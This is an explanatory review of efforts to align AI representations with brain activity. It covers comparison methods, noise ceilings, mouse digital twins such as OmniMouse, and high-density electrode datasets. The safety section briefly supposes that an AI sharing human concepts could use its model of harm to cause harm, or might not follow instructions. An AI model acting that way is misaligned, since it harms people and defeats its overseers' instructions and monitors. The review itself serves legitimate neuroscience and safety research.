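# Technological advances that could make it easier to align AI representations with those of brains

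## Aligned representations and the obstacles to them

Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems, such as an AI model and a human brain, encode the same things in similar ways. The term also covers efforts to increase it. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) traces the subject through cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning, where researchers have often studied it under different names and repeated one another's work.

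Much of the current interest dates from 2014, when researchers found that artificial neural networks trained only to label photographs predicted activity in the visual cortex of monkeys better than models scientists had designed by hand. Similar findings followed for language and hearing. Researchers still dispute how deep the resemblance goes, largely because brain recordings are noisy and sparse and there is no agreed way to compare them with a network.

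### One photograph, two patterns of activity

When a person looks at a photograph of a dog on a beach, signals travel from the eye to the visual cortex at the back of the head and then to areas that respond to whole objects and scenes. At each stage, some neurons fire more than others. The pattern of firing across a group of neurons is that group's representation of the photograph.

A network receives the same photograph as a grid of pixel values and passes it through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer computes one number from the numbers in the previous layer. The full list of numbers in a layer is that layer's representation.

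Brain and AI representations can both be written as lists of numbers. A scanner might give 1,000 values for a brain region, and a network layer might have 4,096 units. No entry in one list has an obvious counterpart in the other, so researchers need a method for comparing the lists.

Representations are also less clearly defined in brains than in networks. A neuron's response to the same picture changes with repetition, attention, context and time, and researchers usually average over these changes. Some theorists doubt that "representation" is the right word for anything in a brain, and prefer to describe intelligence as a continuous exchange between an organism and its surroundings. For practical purposes, Muttenthaler and colleagues count an internal response as a representation insofar as it plays a representation-like role in behaviour. This definition is workable, but a recording shows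 only the response, so researchers have to infer its role.

Measuring alignment leaves both the AI model and the brain unchanged, while increasing alignment means changing one of them, in practice the model. The two are easy to confuse because many measurements involve some fitting. If a researcher freezes a network and fits a better mapping from its activity to brain activity, the alignment score goes up, but the network is no more brain-like than before. To increase alignment, the researcher has to alter the network itself, for instance by training it further on brain recordings. The altered network then has to be tested on recordings that were not used in training, because a flexible enough network can learn to turn almost any set of patterns into almost any other.

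### Why AI safety researchers care

One problem in AI safety is ontology identification, or finding the patterns inside an AI system that correspond to human concepts. For example, an operator may want to know whether a model that plans factory work predicts any injuries. The model may well encode the answer, but in a form of its own that nobody has labelled. If models and brains represent the world using similar concepts, the operator can be somewhat confident that the model has a pattern corresponding to injury, and brain recordings might help to find it. Otherwise, there may be no single pattern to find.

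Robustness is the other main reason to align AI representations with those of brains. Changes to an image too small for a person to notice can make a network label a panda as a gibbon. Human vision is much more robust to such changes. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, propose building models of sensory systems from recordings, working out what makes them robust, and building the same properties into AI. They also suggest further training on brain data to make systems do what their designers intend. They describe many of the proposals in this area as embryonic.

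However, an AI system can share human concepts without sharing human values. A torturer needs an accurate idea of pain, and a con artist needs a good model of what the victim believes. A system with a perfectly human representation of harm could use it to avoid harm or to cause it. Mineault and colleagues accept much of this. They recommend copying only some properties of the brain, such as robust perception, because people also wage war, favour their own group and fall for manipulation.

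Representations and behaviour are also only loosely linked. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that two systems can produce the same outputs from different representations, and that systems with similar early stages can differ in later ones. They also cite a 2023 experiment by Sucholutsky and Griffiths on learning from few examples, in which models highly aligned with people and models highly misaligned with them both generalized well from little data, while those in between needed far more. Partly improving alignment may therefore not improve performance. A modest safety case remains, which is that shared concepts would make it easier to write an instruction or build a monitor, though the system might still not follow the instruction.

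### Two ways to compare a network with a brain

The most common tool is the encoding model, which predicts brain responses from a stimulus by way of a network's activity. A typical study goes like this:

1. Volunteers look at, say, 1,200 pictures while a machine records their brain activity.
2. The researchers run the same pictures through a network and save the activity of one layer.
3. On 1,000 of the pictures, they fit a mapping: for each recorded spot in the brain, a set of weights that turns the layer's activity into a predicted response.
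4. They use the mapping to predict responses to the 200 pictures they held back, and correlate the predictions with the recordings.

The mapping is usually linear, so each predicted response is a weighted sum of the layer's units. *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment* (Oota, Chen and colleagues, 2023) names ridge regression as the common way to fit it. With 4,096 units and 1,000 pictures, there are more weights than data points, so ordinary regression could fit the training recordings perfectly, including their noise. Ridge regression prevents this by penalizing large weights. It picks the weights w that minimize ‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖², where y holds the recorded responses, X holds the layer's activity and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers choose λ by trying several values on data outside the final test set.

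Representational similarity analysis (RSA) fits no weights at all. It asks whether two systems treat the same pairs of stimuli as similar. Take three pictures, of a dog, a wolf and a car. The researcher correlates the brain's pattern for the dog with its pattern for the wolf and subtracts the result from one. A correlation of 0.8 gives a dissimilarity of 0.2. Doing this for every pair, first in the brain and then in the network, gives two dissimilarity matrices. Each matrix is symmetric with zeros on its diagonal, so three numbers describe it completely:

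| Pair | Brain region | Network layer |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and wolf | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Dog and car | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Wolf and car | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The last step compares the two columns, often by rank. From most to least similar, the brain's order is dog–wolf, wolf–car, dog–car. The network's order is dog–wolf, dog–car, wolf–car. Only the last two pairs are swapped, which gives a Spearman rank correlation of 0.5. If the network had also put the dog and the car furthest apart, the score would have been 1, however much the numbers differed. Three pairs are far too few for a real study, but 100 pictures give 4,950 pairs.

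Because RSA compares only these matrices, it works between systems that have nothing physical in common. In 2008, Kriegeskorte and colleagues used it to show that a high-level visual area has a similar representational structure in monkeys and people, using electrode recordings from the monkeys and brain scans of the people. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) applies the rank version of RSA to networks, human brain scans, monkey electrode recordings and human similarity judgments, then checks the result with ridge encoding models.

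### The noise ceiling

If someone sees the same picture twice, the two recordings of their brain activity will differ. Even a perfect model of how the brain responds to the picture couldn't predict the random part of that difference. The noise ceiling is the highest score such a model could reach, and a raw score is hard to interpret without it.

Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, start from the usual assumption that each recording is a fixed signal plus independent noise. Averaging n repeats leaves the signal alone and divides the variance of the noise by n. The ceiling on a correlation score is then

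√( S / (S + N/n) )

where S is the variance of the signal and N the variance of the noise in one recording.

Suppose two repeats correlate at 0.5, which means signal and noise have equal variance. Averaging the repeats halves the noise variance, so the signal makes up 1/1.5, or 0.67, of the average's total variance. This share is the average's reliability. The standard split-half correction, which *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* sets out for brain scans, gives the same figure, 2 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67. A perfect model would correlate with the average at the square root of 0.67, which is 0.82. A network with a raw score of 0.41 has therefore reached 0.41/0.82, or 0.50, of the maximum possible score.

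With ten repeats the ceiling rises to 0.95. The network's raw score would also rise, to about 0.48, because its predictions would be compared with less noisy data. Its normalized score would stay at 0.50, so normalized scores are better for comparisons across datasets. A normalized correlation of 0.50, when squared, means that the network accounts for only a quarter of the explainable variance.

The square root matters, and Maier and colleagues report that researchers often leave it out. In the example that would mean dividing by 0.67 and announcing 0.61. (Where the score is a share of variance explained and not a correlation, there should be no square root.)

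A subtler error comes from treating different people, or different days, as repeats of one measurement. Because brains differ, some of what looks like noise between two people is signal that a model fitted to each person could predict. Maier and colleagues tested the common estimators on simulated recordings, where they knew the true ceiling, and compared the results with two sets of brain scans and one of EEG, which records voltages on the scalp. When responses varied between repeats in this way, the estimates were too low. For scores on single recordings, two popular methods gave estimates that stayed too low however many people the researchers added. A ceiling that is too low makes every model measured against it look better than it is, and may explain why some published scores exceed their ceilings. Where only a lower bound on the ceiling is available, Maier and colleagues advise reporting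 a range from the raw score to the normalized one, which in the example would be 0.41 to 0.50.

### What the instruments resolve

No instrument records every neuron in a human brain at the speed of thought. Each one gives up something:

| Instrument | Detail in space | Detail in time | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI, which tracks blood oxygen | Voxels, small blocks of tissue that each hold many thousands of neurons; covers the whole brain | Seconds | Mostly people |
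| MEG, which picks up magnetic fields outside the head | Coarse; hard to trace a signal to its source | Milliseconds | Mostly people |
| Calcium imaging, which films neurons that glow when active | Single neurons, often thousands at once, within the microscope's view | Fractions of a second, since the glow outlasts the firing | Mostly animals |
| Electrodes in or on the brain | Down to single neurons, but only near the contacts | Milliseconds | Animals, and some patients |

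A typical whole-brain fMRI scan takes one to four seconds, according to Oota and colleagues. A fluent reader gets through several words in that time, so a single scan blends the responses to all of them. MEG can separate the responses to individual words but locates them less precisely, so researchers sometimes combine the two instruments. In 2014 Cichy and colleagues used RSA to match MEG patterns at each moment with fMRI patterns in each region, which let them track the brain's response to an image in both time and space.

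### Five obstacles

**Noise.** A noise ceiling corrects the scale of a score but cannot recover detail that the recording lost. Researchers therefore tend to drop their worst data. *Extremely coarse learning objectives* keeps only voxels and electrodes that pass a reliability threshold. This is sensible, but the resulting score describes only the part of the brain that the instruments measured well. Showing each picture several times reduces noise but leaves time for fewer pictures, since showing 1,000 pictures ten times takes as long as showing 10,000 once.

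If half the neurons in a voxel prefer faces and the other half prefer houses, the voxel may respond equally to both. An electrode avoids this blurring but records only the neurons beside it. The choice of brain region can also radically change the result of a comparison with an AI model.

**Number and variety of stimuli.** Shape and texture are correlated in ordinary photographs, where things shaped like cats also have fur. A network that relies on texture can therefore predict the activity of neurons that respond to shape, and the two will look aligned until they are tested on pictures in which shape and texture don't match. The same problem arises when researchers study a network without comparing it to a brain. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite a study of the language model BERT in which neurons appeared to encode song titles when tested on one dataset and dates of historical events when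 tested on another. In both cases, more stimuli of the same kind would not have exposed the mistake.

**Ambiguity of the comparison.** Muttenthaler and colleagues imagine two systems that both carry signals A and B. One devotes 99% of its neurons to A and 1% to B, and the other does the reverse. Regression would rate them as identical, since the mapping can give larger weights to the 1%. RSA would rate them as very different, since A dominates the distances in one system and B in the other. Both results are defensible, because regression measures what information is present, while RSA also reflects how much of the system's activity is devoted to it.

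Smaller choices in how alignment is measured also cause problems. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) scores every layer of a model and reports the best one, as is common. This can inflate a noisy score unless the layer is chosen using separate data. Critics cited in *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) think linear prediction and RSA are both too flexible to tell good models from bad ones. In *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026), most of a gain in alignment score was generic rather than specific to the brain data.

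**Lack of causal evidence.** Encoding models and RSA both yield correlations, but a high correlation does not show that a network works as the brain does. *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (Guest and Martin, 2023) states the rule that would justify this conclusion: if a model correlates with brain data, then it does what brains do. This rule implies that a model that does not do what brains do will not correlate with brain data. Networks that mistake pandas for gibbons are counterexamples, because they still correlate well with brains. Researchers usually respond by adjusting the network and keeping the rule.

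A model that works the way brains do will correlate with brain data, but it is a fallacy to infer from the correlation that a model works that way. Different mechanisms can produce the same result, just as two sorting algorithms can return the same list by different steps.

This argument is sound against the claim that a high score proves a shared mechanism. It is weaker against the claim that a high score only makes one more likely, and Guest and Martin themselves do not recommend deductive rules for inductive problems. A high score is stronger evidence if rival mechanisms would have scored worse, but testing how well models predict responses to everyday photographs often can't show whether they would have. *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) therefore argues that models should explain the results of controlled experiments, in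 which a scientist varies one factor to test a hypothesis, instead of competing on prediction. For example, a picture with the outline of one animal and the skin of another can be used to test whether a model relies more on shape or texture.

A pattern of brain activity can track a stimulus accurately even if the rest of the brain doesn't use it. To test whether the brain uses the pattern, researchers have to change the activity and see whether behaviour changes too. This is routine in artificial neural networks, possible in animals and rarely possible in people.

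## Imaging two million neurons in mice

Small samples of neurons and a narrow range of stimuli are two obstacles to alignment that are easiest to tackle in mice. Researchers can breed mice whose neurons glow when active, replace a small piece of skull with a window, and film thousands of cells at once. They have pooled these recordings from many animals to train networks that predict how a mouse's visual cortex will respond to videos the mouse has never seen.

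### Filming neurons through a window

The mice carry a gene for a protein that fluoresces when it binds calcium. Calcium enters a neuron as it fires, so active neurons brighten. During a recording, the mouse is awake with its head held still, and it can run on a treadmill while it watches a monitor. A camera tracks its pupil.

Brain tissue scatters light, so under an ordinary fluorescence microscope the glow of one cell mixes with the glow of cells above and below it. Two-photon microscopy reduces this mixing by using an infrared laser. A single infrared photon carries too little energy to make the protein glow, so a molecule has to absorb two almost simultaneously, and the chance of that rises with the square of the light's intensity. Where the beam has spread to ten times the area of its focus, the intensity falls to a tenth and each molecule glows only a hundredth as brightly. Most of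 the glow therefore comes from the plane in focus. Infrared light also scatters less, as *Multiregion neuronal activity* explains. The microscope builds up an image point by point as the laser sweeps across the tissue.

Early two-photon microscopes could image less than a millimetre of brain. *A large field of view two-photon mesoscope with subcellular resolution* (Sofroniew, Flickinger and colleagues, 2016) described an instrument that can image anywhere in a cylinder 5 mm across and 1 mm deep. It resolves details of about 0.7 micrometres sideways and 4 in depth, enough to separate cell bodies some 10 micrometres wide. Because scanning takes time, users still have to trade area for speed. According to *Multiphoton Neurophotonics*, such microscopes can film a few small regions about 50 times a second or the entire field about once a second. By scanning several depths together at slow rates,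 researchers have imaged up to about a million neurons almost simultaneously.

Most of the mouse studies below recorded several thousand neurons per session at 6 to 14 frames a second. A mouse brain has about 100 million neurons, according to Sofroniew (2017, *Q&A*), so a session with 10,000 of them covers one in ten thousand. Software outlines each cell and estimates its firing from its brightness. Because the frames are 70 to 170 milliseconds apart, the recordings don't capture the precise timing of the firing.

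### A shared core and a readout for each neuron

A digital twin is a network that predicts how recorded neurons will respond to new stimuli. Most encoding models take their features from a network trained for another task, but a digital twin can learn its features from the neurons' recorded responses.

Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, built theirs around a core and a set of readouts. The core takes in video and produces 512 feature maps, each a grid showing how strongly one learned feature is present at each place in the image. Every neuron then has its own readout, which consists of a location on the grid and a weight for each feature. The predicted response is

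r = exp(w · h + b)

where h holds the 512 feature values at the neuron's location, w holds its weights and b is a baseline. The exponential keeps the response positive. Altogether a readout has 515 numbers: two coordinates, 512 weights and b.

Suppose one neuron fires when a vertical edge moves left across the upper right of the screen. Its readout would take features from that location and put large weights on those that track leftward motion and vertical edges. A neuron that responds most to rightward motion would use the same core with different readout weights.

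Two smaller modules handle the mouse's movements. One uses eye tracking to calculate how the screen looks from the mouse's point of view, and the other turns running speed and pupil size into an estimate of arousal. Removing either module reduced the model's accuracy by 2% to 3%. Training adjusts all four parts of the model together to minimize r − y log r, summed over neurons and moments, where r is the predicted response and y is the recorded response. For any y, this quantity is smallest when r equals y. Using squared error instead made predictions 9.6% worse.

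Combining a shared core with a separate readout for each neuron suits the data. Visual neurons in different mice do similar things, so recordings from every neuron in every mouse can help to train the core. Only a neuron's own recordings can determine its readout.

### Fitting a new mouse

Wang and colleagues trained a core on eight mice, using more than 900 minutes of responses from about 66,000 neurons to natural video. They then froze the core and fitted the rest of the model to four new mice, using 4 to 76 minutes of video per mouse. For comparison, they trained models of the same design from scratch on each new mouse alone.

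On natural video, models with the pooled core needed less than 30 minutes of data to pass a median normalized correlation of 0.65 in every mouse, while models without it needed more than 60. The reduction was larger for drifting Gabor patches, which are small striped patterns with blurred edges. Models with the pooled core passed 0.55 with 16 minutes of data, while models without it needed more than an hour. Mineault and colleagues give the second figure as 76 minutes, the largest amount that Wang and colleagues tried. By either figure, the pooled core reduced the data needed roughly fourfold.

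The result for Gabor patches is more informative than the one for natural video, because no part of the model had trained on Gabor patches. A network that only exploited regularities in everyday scenes should have done badly on them. The pooled core also helped with flashing dots, moving dots, noise patterns and still photographs.

Wang and colleagues then repeated classic laboratory measurements inside the model. For the 11% of neurons most sensitive to orientation in the model, the predicted preferred angle was typically within 4 degrees of the angle measured in the animal. With a looser threshold that included 43% of neurons, the typical difference was 7 degrees. So a twin can replace a mouse in at least some controlled experiments, the kind of experiment Bowers and colleagues want to test models with. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* uses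 a twin this way.

The scores still leave much of the explainable variance unexplained. A normalized correlation of 0.65 corresponds to about 42% of it, and 0.55 to about 30%.

The pooled core is most useful when recording time is limited. In the MICrONS project, scientists recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one mouse, then sliced the same tissue and mapped its wiring with an electron microscope. They had an average of 42 minutes of training data per scan and could not collect more. The pooled core raised the median score on these scans from 0.48–0.65 to 0.58–0.76.

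The readouts also contained anatomical information, although the model was not trained on any. A simple classifier identified a neuron's visual area from its 512 readout weights 68% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. It chose the correct one of eleven cell types 32% of the time, compared with 9% by chance. Wang and colleagues found that adding the weights improved cell-type predictions compared with using depth alone. They checked this because cell types sit at different depths and image quality varies with depth.

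### OmniMouse

*OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva et al., 2026) scaled the approach up to 323 recording sessions from 73 mice. The dataset has more than 2.3 million neurons and 150 billion tokens, where a token is one activity reading from one neuron. That comes to about 65,000 readings per neuron, or roughly two hours of recording. The number of distinct cells is lower, because many mice had several sessions and closely spaced imaging planes can record the same cell twice.

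OmniMouse learns by predicting hidden parts of its data. Each training example lasts two seconds, and the model has to predict the final second of activity in 3,072 randomly chosen neurons. A mask determines what other data it receives. One mask provides only the preceding second of activity, which makes the task forecasting. Another provides the activity of other neurons over the same period. A third provides the video and the mouse's behaviour but no neural activity, which is the usual task for a digital twin. When a mask hides the running speed and pupil measurements, the model has to predict them from the neurons. Many of the 119 masks are mixtures, and each training step uses one mask chosen at random.

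In their masks, Willeke and colleagues leave a gap of five readings between the visible past and the part to be predicted. They do this because the software interpolates the slow recordings to 30 readings a second, so a reading just before the target could leak information about it.

Each neuron has a learned identity vector instead of a separate readout, and the shared network uses this vector to look up the neuron's response. These vectors account for most of the 779 million parameters that are specific to a neuron, session or animal. The shared network has between about 1 million and 300 million parameters.

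The table gives the correlation between predicted and recorded values. The behaviour row averages gaze, pupil size and running speed.

| Task | Best earlier model, 8 sessions | OmniMouse 5M, 8 sessions | OmniMouse 5M, 323 sessions | OmniMouse 80M, 323 sessions | OmniMouse 300M, 323 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast from past activity | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Forecast from past activity and video | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
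| Predict from 256 other neurons | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Predict from 256 other neurons and video | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Decode behaviour | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

These scores are not comparable with the higher ones from Wang and colleagues. The OmniMouse scores for neurons use single responses, not averages over repeats, and are not corrected for noise. The usual correction would be awkward here because its noise ceiling treats all variation between repeats as unpredictable, but a model given the activity of neighbouring neurons can predict some of it.

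Trained on eight sessions, OmniMouse beat the earlier models on everything except running speed, so its design helps even without more data. Increasing the number of sessions from 8 to 323 improved performance on every task. Enlarging the shared network helped up to 80 million parameters but hardly at all beyond that. Willeke and colleagues conclude that the amount of recorded data now limits these models more than their size does, the reverse of the usual pattern in language models, where text is plentiful.

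Adding data helped more than enlarging the model, especially when the model received the video as input. In that case, forty times more sessions raised the 5M model's forecasting score by 0.07, while a network sixty times larger added only another 0.02. Without the video, the gains were 0.04 and 0.03. The larger models outperformed the smaller ones only once they had enough data.

Some of the gain from more data may have come from additional recordings of the test animals. Willeke and colleagues tested every model on the same seven mice, and the larger training sets included extra sessions from three of them. The experiment therefore doesn't cleanly separate the benefit of adding new mice from the benefit of recording more from the same ones.

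Results from the Sensorium competitions, public contests in predicting mouse visual cortex activity, are also a reason for caution. OmniMouse beat the 2023 winner by 0.33 to 0.29 on ordinary video and by 0.30 to 0.22 on unfamiliar kinds of stimuli, but much of its lead seems to come from the model's design. An 80-million-parameter model with its pretrained shared network frozen scored 0.313 on ordinary video, against 0.295 for a 5-million-parameter model trained only on the competition's ten mice. When Willeke and colleagues averaged the predictions of five copies of each model, both scored 0.327.

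Recording more of the same kind of data may also bring diminishing returns. Willeke and colleagues suspect that their videos and images are not varied enough, and call for richer tasks and stimuli as well as more neurons. They also suggest, by analogy with language models, that larger datasets might lead to sudden new abilities, though their own curves are smooth and show no sign of this yet. They have promised to release the full dataset, which would let other groups test these ideas.

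### How much recording a twin needs

Mineault and colleagues collected results from ten studies of digital twins and plotted accuracy against recording time. They measured accuracy as the fraction of explainable variance explained, or FEVE. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

FEVE = σ(a log t + c), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the recording time, a sets how steeply accuracy rises and c shifts the curve left or right. Extending the curves gives the time needed to reach 80%, which is equivalent to a normalized correlation of 0.89:

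| Brain area | Projected recording time for 80% |
|---|---|
| Macaque V1, the first visual area of the cortex | 3 hours |
| Mouse V1 | 8 hours |
| Macaque V4, a later area that responds to more complex shapes | 26 hours |

These are best-case projections. Nearly all the studies used natural images and tested their models on the same kind of image. The studies also processed their data in different ways. Where a study reported only correlations, Mineault and colleagues squared them as an approximation.

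There is a good reason to expect such a curve for a readout. If the core is already correct, fitting a readout is a regression. Mineault and colleagues show that in a simple linear case

FEVE ≈ N / (N + Mv)

where N is the number of observations, M is the number of weights and v is the variance of the noise relative to the signal. With 500 weights and v = 2, 1,000 observations give 50%, 2,000 give 67% and 4,000 give 80%. This is the same S-shaped curve with a slope of exactly 1, provided the logarithm is natural.

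An incorrect core puts a ceiling on the twin's accuracy however much data there is, because the readout can't use features that the core doesn't compute. The twin's accuracy is roughly this ceiling multiplied by the fraction of it that the readout has reached. If the core could support 70% and the readout has reached 90% of that, the twin explains 63%. A poor core also makes the readout learn more slowly, since whatever the core misses behaves like extra noise.

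Mineault and colleagues estimated both slopes from a 2021 study of mouse V1 by Lurz and colleagues. The slope was 1.13 for the readout, close to the theoretical value of 1, and 0.15 for the core. With natural logarithms, doubling the data adds 0.69 times the slope to the number inside σ. Starting from 50%, this raises the readout to 69% but the core to only 53%. Going from 50% to 80% would take about 3.4 times as much data for the readout and about 10,000 times as much for the core.

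The core needs more data than a readout because it has to discover features, including combinations that no weighted sum of pixels could produce, whereas a readout only has to weight features that already exist. However, the core can also draw on far more data. Mineault and colleagues measure its data as recording time multiplied by the number of neurons, so filming a second set of 10,000 neurons counts as much as filming the first set for twice as long. This is why pooling data across mice works, and why Wang and colleagues could fit a new animal so quickly.

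The figure of 10,000 is only a rough estimate, because it depends on a five-parameter curve fitted to a single study and assumes that extra neurons and extra minutes are interchangeable. The slow, steady gains in OmniMouse are consistent with the overall trend, though. Mineault and colleagues tentatively conclude that, with a good pooled core, two to three hours of recording from each animal should be enough for most visual areas, which is about as long as one electrode session allows.

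### Looking inside the twin

Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, checked whether the internal responses of Wang and colleagues' model resemble those of a mouse's visual system. They showed the model drifting stripes and moving patterns of lines and dots, recorded 2,000 units in each of several layers, and compared the units' responses with existing recordings from mouse retina and V1.

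They averaged four alignment scores, including RSA and linear prediction. The core's recurrent stage, which carries information forward in time, came closest to V1, with a score of 0.53. The earlier layers of the core scored between 0.21 and 0.32, and the readout stage scored 0.38. An average of four different measures has no clear meaning by itself, but the ranking agrees with the rest of their analysis, in which the recurrent stage also separated the stimuli best.

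Other stages of the model were less like the brain. Some units in the early layers stayed active throughout every stimulus and showed no preference for any of them, and Bertram and colleagues found no such group in the retina or V1. The readout stage had many separate clusters of near-identical units, whereas neurons in V1 form a continuum in which one type of response shades into the next. The model then added these units together to predict the responses of individual neurons. Those predictions did form a continuum like that of V1, but too many of them were brief bursts. Bertram and colleagues call the model only a "partial digital twin".

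The mismatch with the retina is not very surprising, since the training data came entirely from the cortex and did not constrain the early layers to work like the eye. The readout is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to copy the brain's methods, because a large enough set of specialized features can fit almost any neuron, whether or not the brain combines features that way. Bertram and colleagues suggest adding recurrence to the early layers, as in the retina, and making the readout work with fewer, more mixed features. They have not yet trained a model with these changes, and they examined only one twin with a limited set of stimuli.

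Their results also bear on the scaling curves, which measure only how accurate the predictions are. Anyone building a core whose features an AI system could adopt will need to check those features as well as the predictions.

### From mouse vision to human concepts

Mice are useful partly because researchers can study the activity and the wiring of the same cells. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* reports that, in the MICrONS data, neurons with similar responses to video tend to be connected, both within and between visual areas. Such findings could help researchers choose between two models that predict responses equally well but imply different wiring.

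Mouse data may also help make AI models more robust. Mice, like people, have to cope with visual noise, and Mineault and colleagues cite an experiment in which training an image classifier to match activity in mouse V1 made it more accurate on noisy pictures.

These recordings come from the visual cortex of mice watching videos with no task to perform. They can show how neurons encode edges, motion and position. But the operator of the factory model hoped to find concepts such as injury, and these recordings can't show how a person represents an injury, let alone consent or a broken promise. Mice presumably have some representation of danger, but these experiments did not look for it, and it might differ from ours in ways that matter for safety.

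Even macaques, the standard stand-in for people in vision research, have visual representations that differ from human ones. Mineault and colleagues suggest training a core on macaques and then adjusting it with non-invasive human recordings. This plan could follow a method already tested in mice, which trains a core on data pooled across individuals and fits a small readout to each new one. The mouse work doesn't show how quickly a model would improve with more data from the areas of the human brain that deal with abstract ideas, so nobody can yet say how many hours of recording those areas would need.

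## High-density electrodes in monkeys and people

The European Animal Research Association notes in *Hair-thin probes advance brain research across species* that calcium imaging can miss fast electrical signals and may require genetic modification, which limits its use in people. Electrodes avoid both problems. Silicon probes with hundreds of recording sites now let researchers follow many single neurons at once in monkeys and, for a few minutes during brain surgery, in people.

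### Telling neighbouring neurons apart

The best-known high-density probe is Neuropixels, which came out in 2017. About 1,700 laboratories now use it, according to the Chinese news report *比头发丝还细，科学家用一根探针“监听”人类大脑* (凤凰网科技, 2026). The first version has 960 recording sites along a shank thinner than a hair and can read 384 of them at a time. The sites are about 20 micrometres apart, so a spike from one neuron usually reaches several of them.

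Suppose neuron A lies near the top of three neighbouring recording sites and neuron B near the bottom. Each spike from A measures 100 microvolts at the top site, 60 at the middle and 20 at the bottom, while each spike from B measures 20, 60 and 100. A single electrode at the middle site would register 60 microvolts for both neurons, but recording from all three sites makes them easy to tell apart.

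Spike-sorting software separates the spikes of hundreds of neurons. It learns a template for each neuron, the typical shape of its spike across nearby recording sites, and searches the recording for matches. Some of the resulting clusters, called multi-units, still mix spikes from several neurons.

Heartbeat and breathing shift the brain against the probe, which makes sorting harder. A shift of 20 micrometres would move A's pattern along by one site, so the software might mistake A for a new neuron. Brown, Okorokova and colleagues (2026), in *High-Density Multi-Depth Human Recordings Using 45 mm Long Neuropixels Probes*, corrected for this with software. They also found that the brain moved much less when they inserted the probe through a small hole in the skull instead of a wide opening.

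If an fMRI voxel contains 50,000 neurons firing at the same rate, and 500 of them double their rate in response to the word "injury", the average rises by 1%, which noise could easily hide. A probe beside those 500 neurons would show some of them doubling their rate, and would time each spike to within a millisecond. Spike shape also helps distinguish inhibitory neurons, which tend to have narrower spikes, from excitatory ones, whereas a voxel combines the activity of both.

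But the probe has to be in the right place, because it samples only a thin line of tissue. Its 384 active sites span roughly 4 to 8 millimetres, depending on which ones the researcher switches on.

### Old and new macaque datasets

Many comparisons between vision networks and brains rely on macaque recordings published in 2015. They cover V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late visual area that responds to whole objects. Leutenegger (2026), in *Cross-Species RSA Reveals Conserved Early Visual Alignment but Divergent Higher-Area Rankings*, counts 88 neurons in V4 and 168 in IT. But *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality* describes the 168 as multi-unit recordings, so each may combine several cells. The monkeys viewed 3,200 grey-scale images, but these showed only 64 objects from eight categories, pasted onto natural scenes at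 different positions, sizes and angles.

*An extensive dataset of spiking activity to reveal the syntax of the ventral stream* (Papale, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the THINGS Ventral Stream Spiking Dataset (TVSD), which has about seven times as many images, all photographs of a wide range of objects. The recordings come from Utah arrays, small grids of electrodes that stay in the brain. A typical array has 64 electrodes about 0.4 millimetres apart, twenty times the spacing on a Neuropixels probe. Neighbouring electrodes therefore rarely pick up the same spike, which makes spike sorting harder, and TVSD contains multi-unit activity.

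Both datasets cover the ventral stream, the visual pathway that specializes in recognizing objects. The dorsal stream, which handles motion and spatial relations, had much less data. Previously, the largest set of dorsal responses to natural video had 45 neurons. *STSBench* (Trepka, Xia and colleagues, 2025) used Neuropixels to record 2,244 units in two dorsal areas, MT and MST, while monkeys watched short clips filmed with head-mounted cameras.

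| | 2015 benchmark | TVSD | STSBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaques | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Areas | V4, IT | V1, V4, IT | MT, MST |
| Recordings | 88 in V4, 168 in IT | 15 Utah arrays | 2,244 units from 8 sessions |
| Stimuli | 3,200 composite images | About 22,000 photographs | About 4,500 video clips, 200 ms each |
| Test set | Varies between studies | 100 images, 30 times each | 40 clips, repeated |

TVSD contains only one response to most images, which is reasonable for training because fitting a mapping averages out noise across images. Testing a model requires less noisy data, so the dataset contains 30 responses to each test image. If two single responses to the same image correlate at only 0.2, the average of 30 has a reliability of 0.88 and a noise ceiling of 0.94.

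To reduce noise, Trepka and colleagues kept only units whose responses to separate sets of repeats correlated above 0.5. A model's score on STSBench is therefore weak evidence of how well it predicts neurons whose activity depends more on attention or on what the monkey expects.

The new probes also collect data faster. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* used 32-channel probes and needed 32 sessions to isolate 255 neurons in V4, or about eight per session. STSBench averages 280 per session. The comparison favors STSBench because Trepka and colleagues counted multi-units as well as single neurons, while the earlier team counted only well-isolated cells, but the difference is still large. According to 凤凰网科技, Tirin Moore, the senior researcher on STSBench, describes a more modest improvement in his field, from a little over 20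 primate neurons on a good day to at least 100 routinely.

### Tenfold growth in 5 years or in 17

In 2011, Stevenson and Kording estimated that the number of neurons electrodes could record at once had doubled about every 7.4 years for five decades (cited in *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons*, 2024). In 2024, Mineault and colleagues updated the trend with recordings made since 1990 and found a doubling time of 5.2 years for electrodes and 1.6 years for imaging.

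At these rates, a tenfold increase (3.32 doublings) takes about 17 years for electrodes and 5 years for imaging. Mineault and colleagues project that by 2035 electrode recordings of 10,000 neurons will be common and imaging will reach 10 million neurons.

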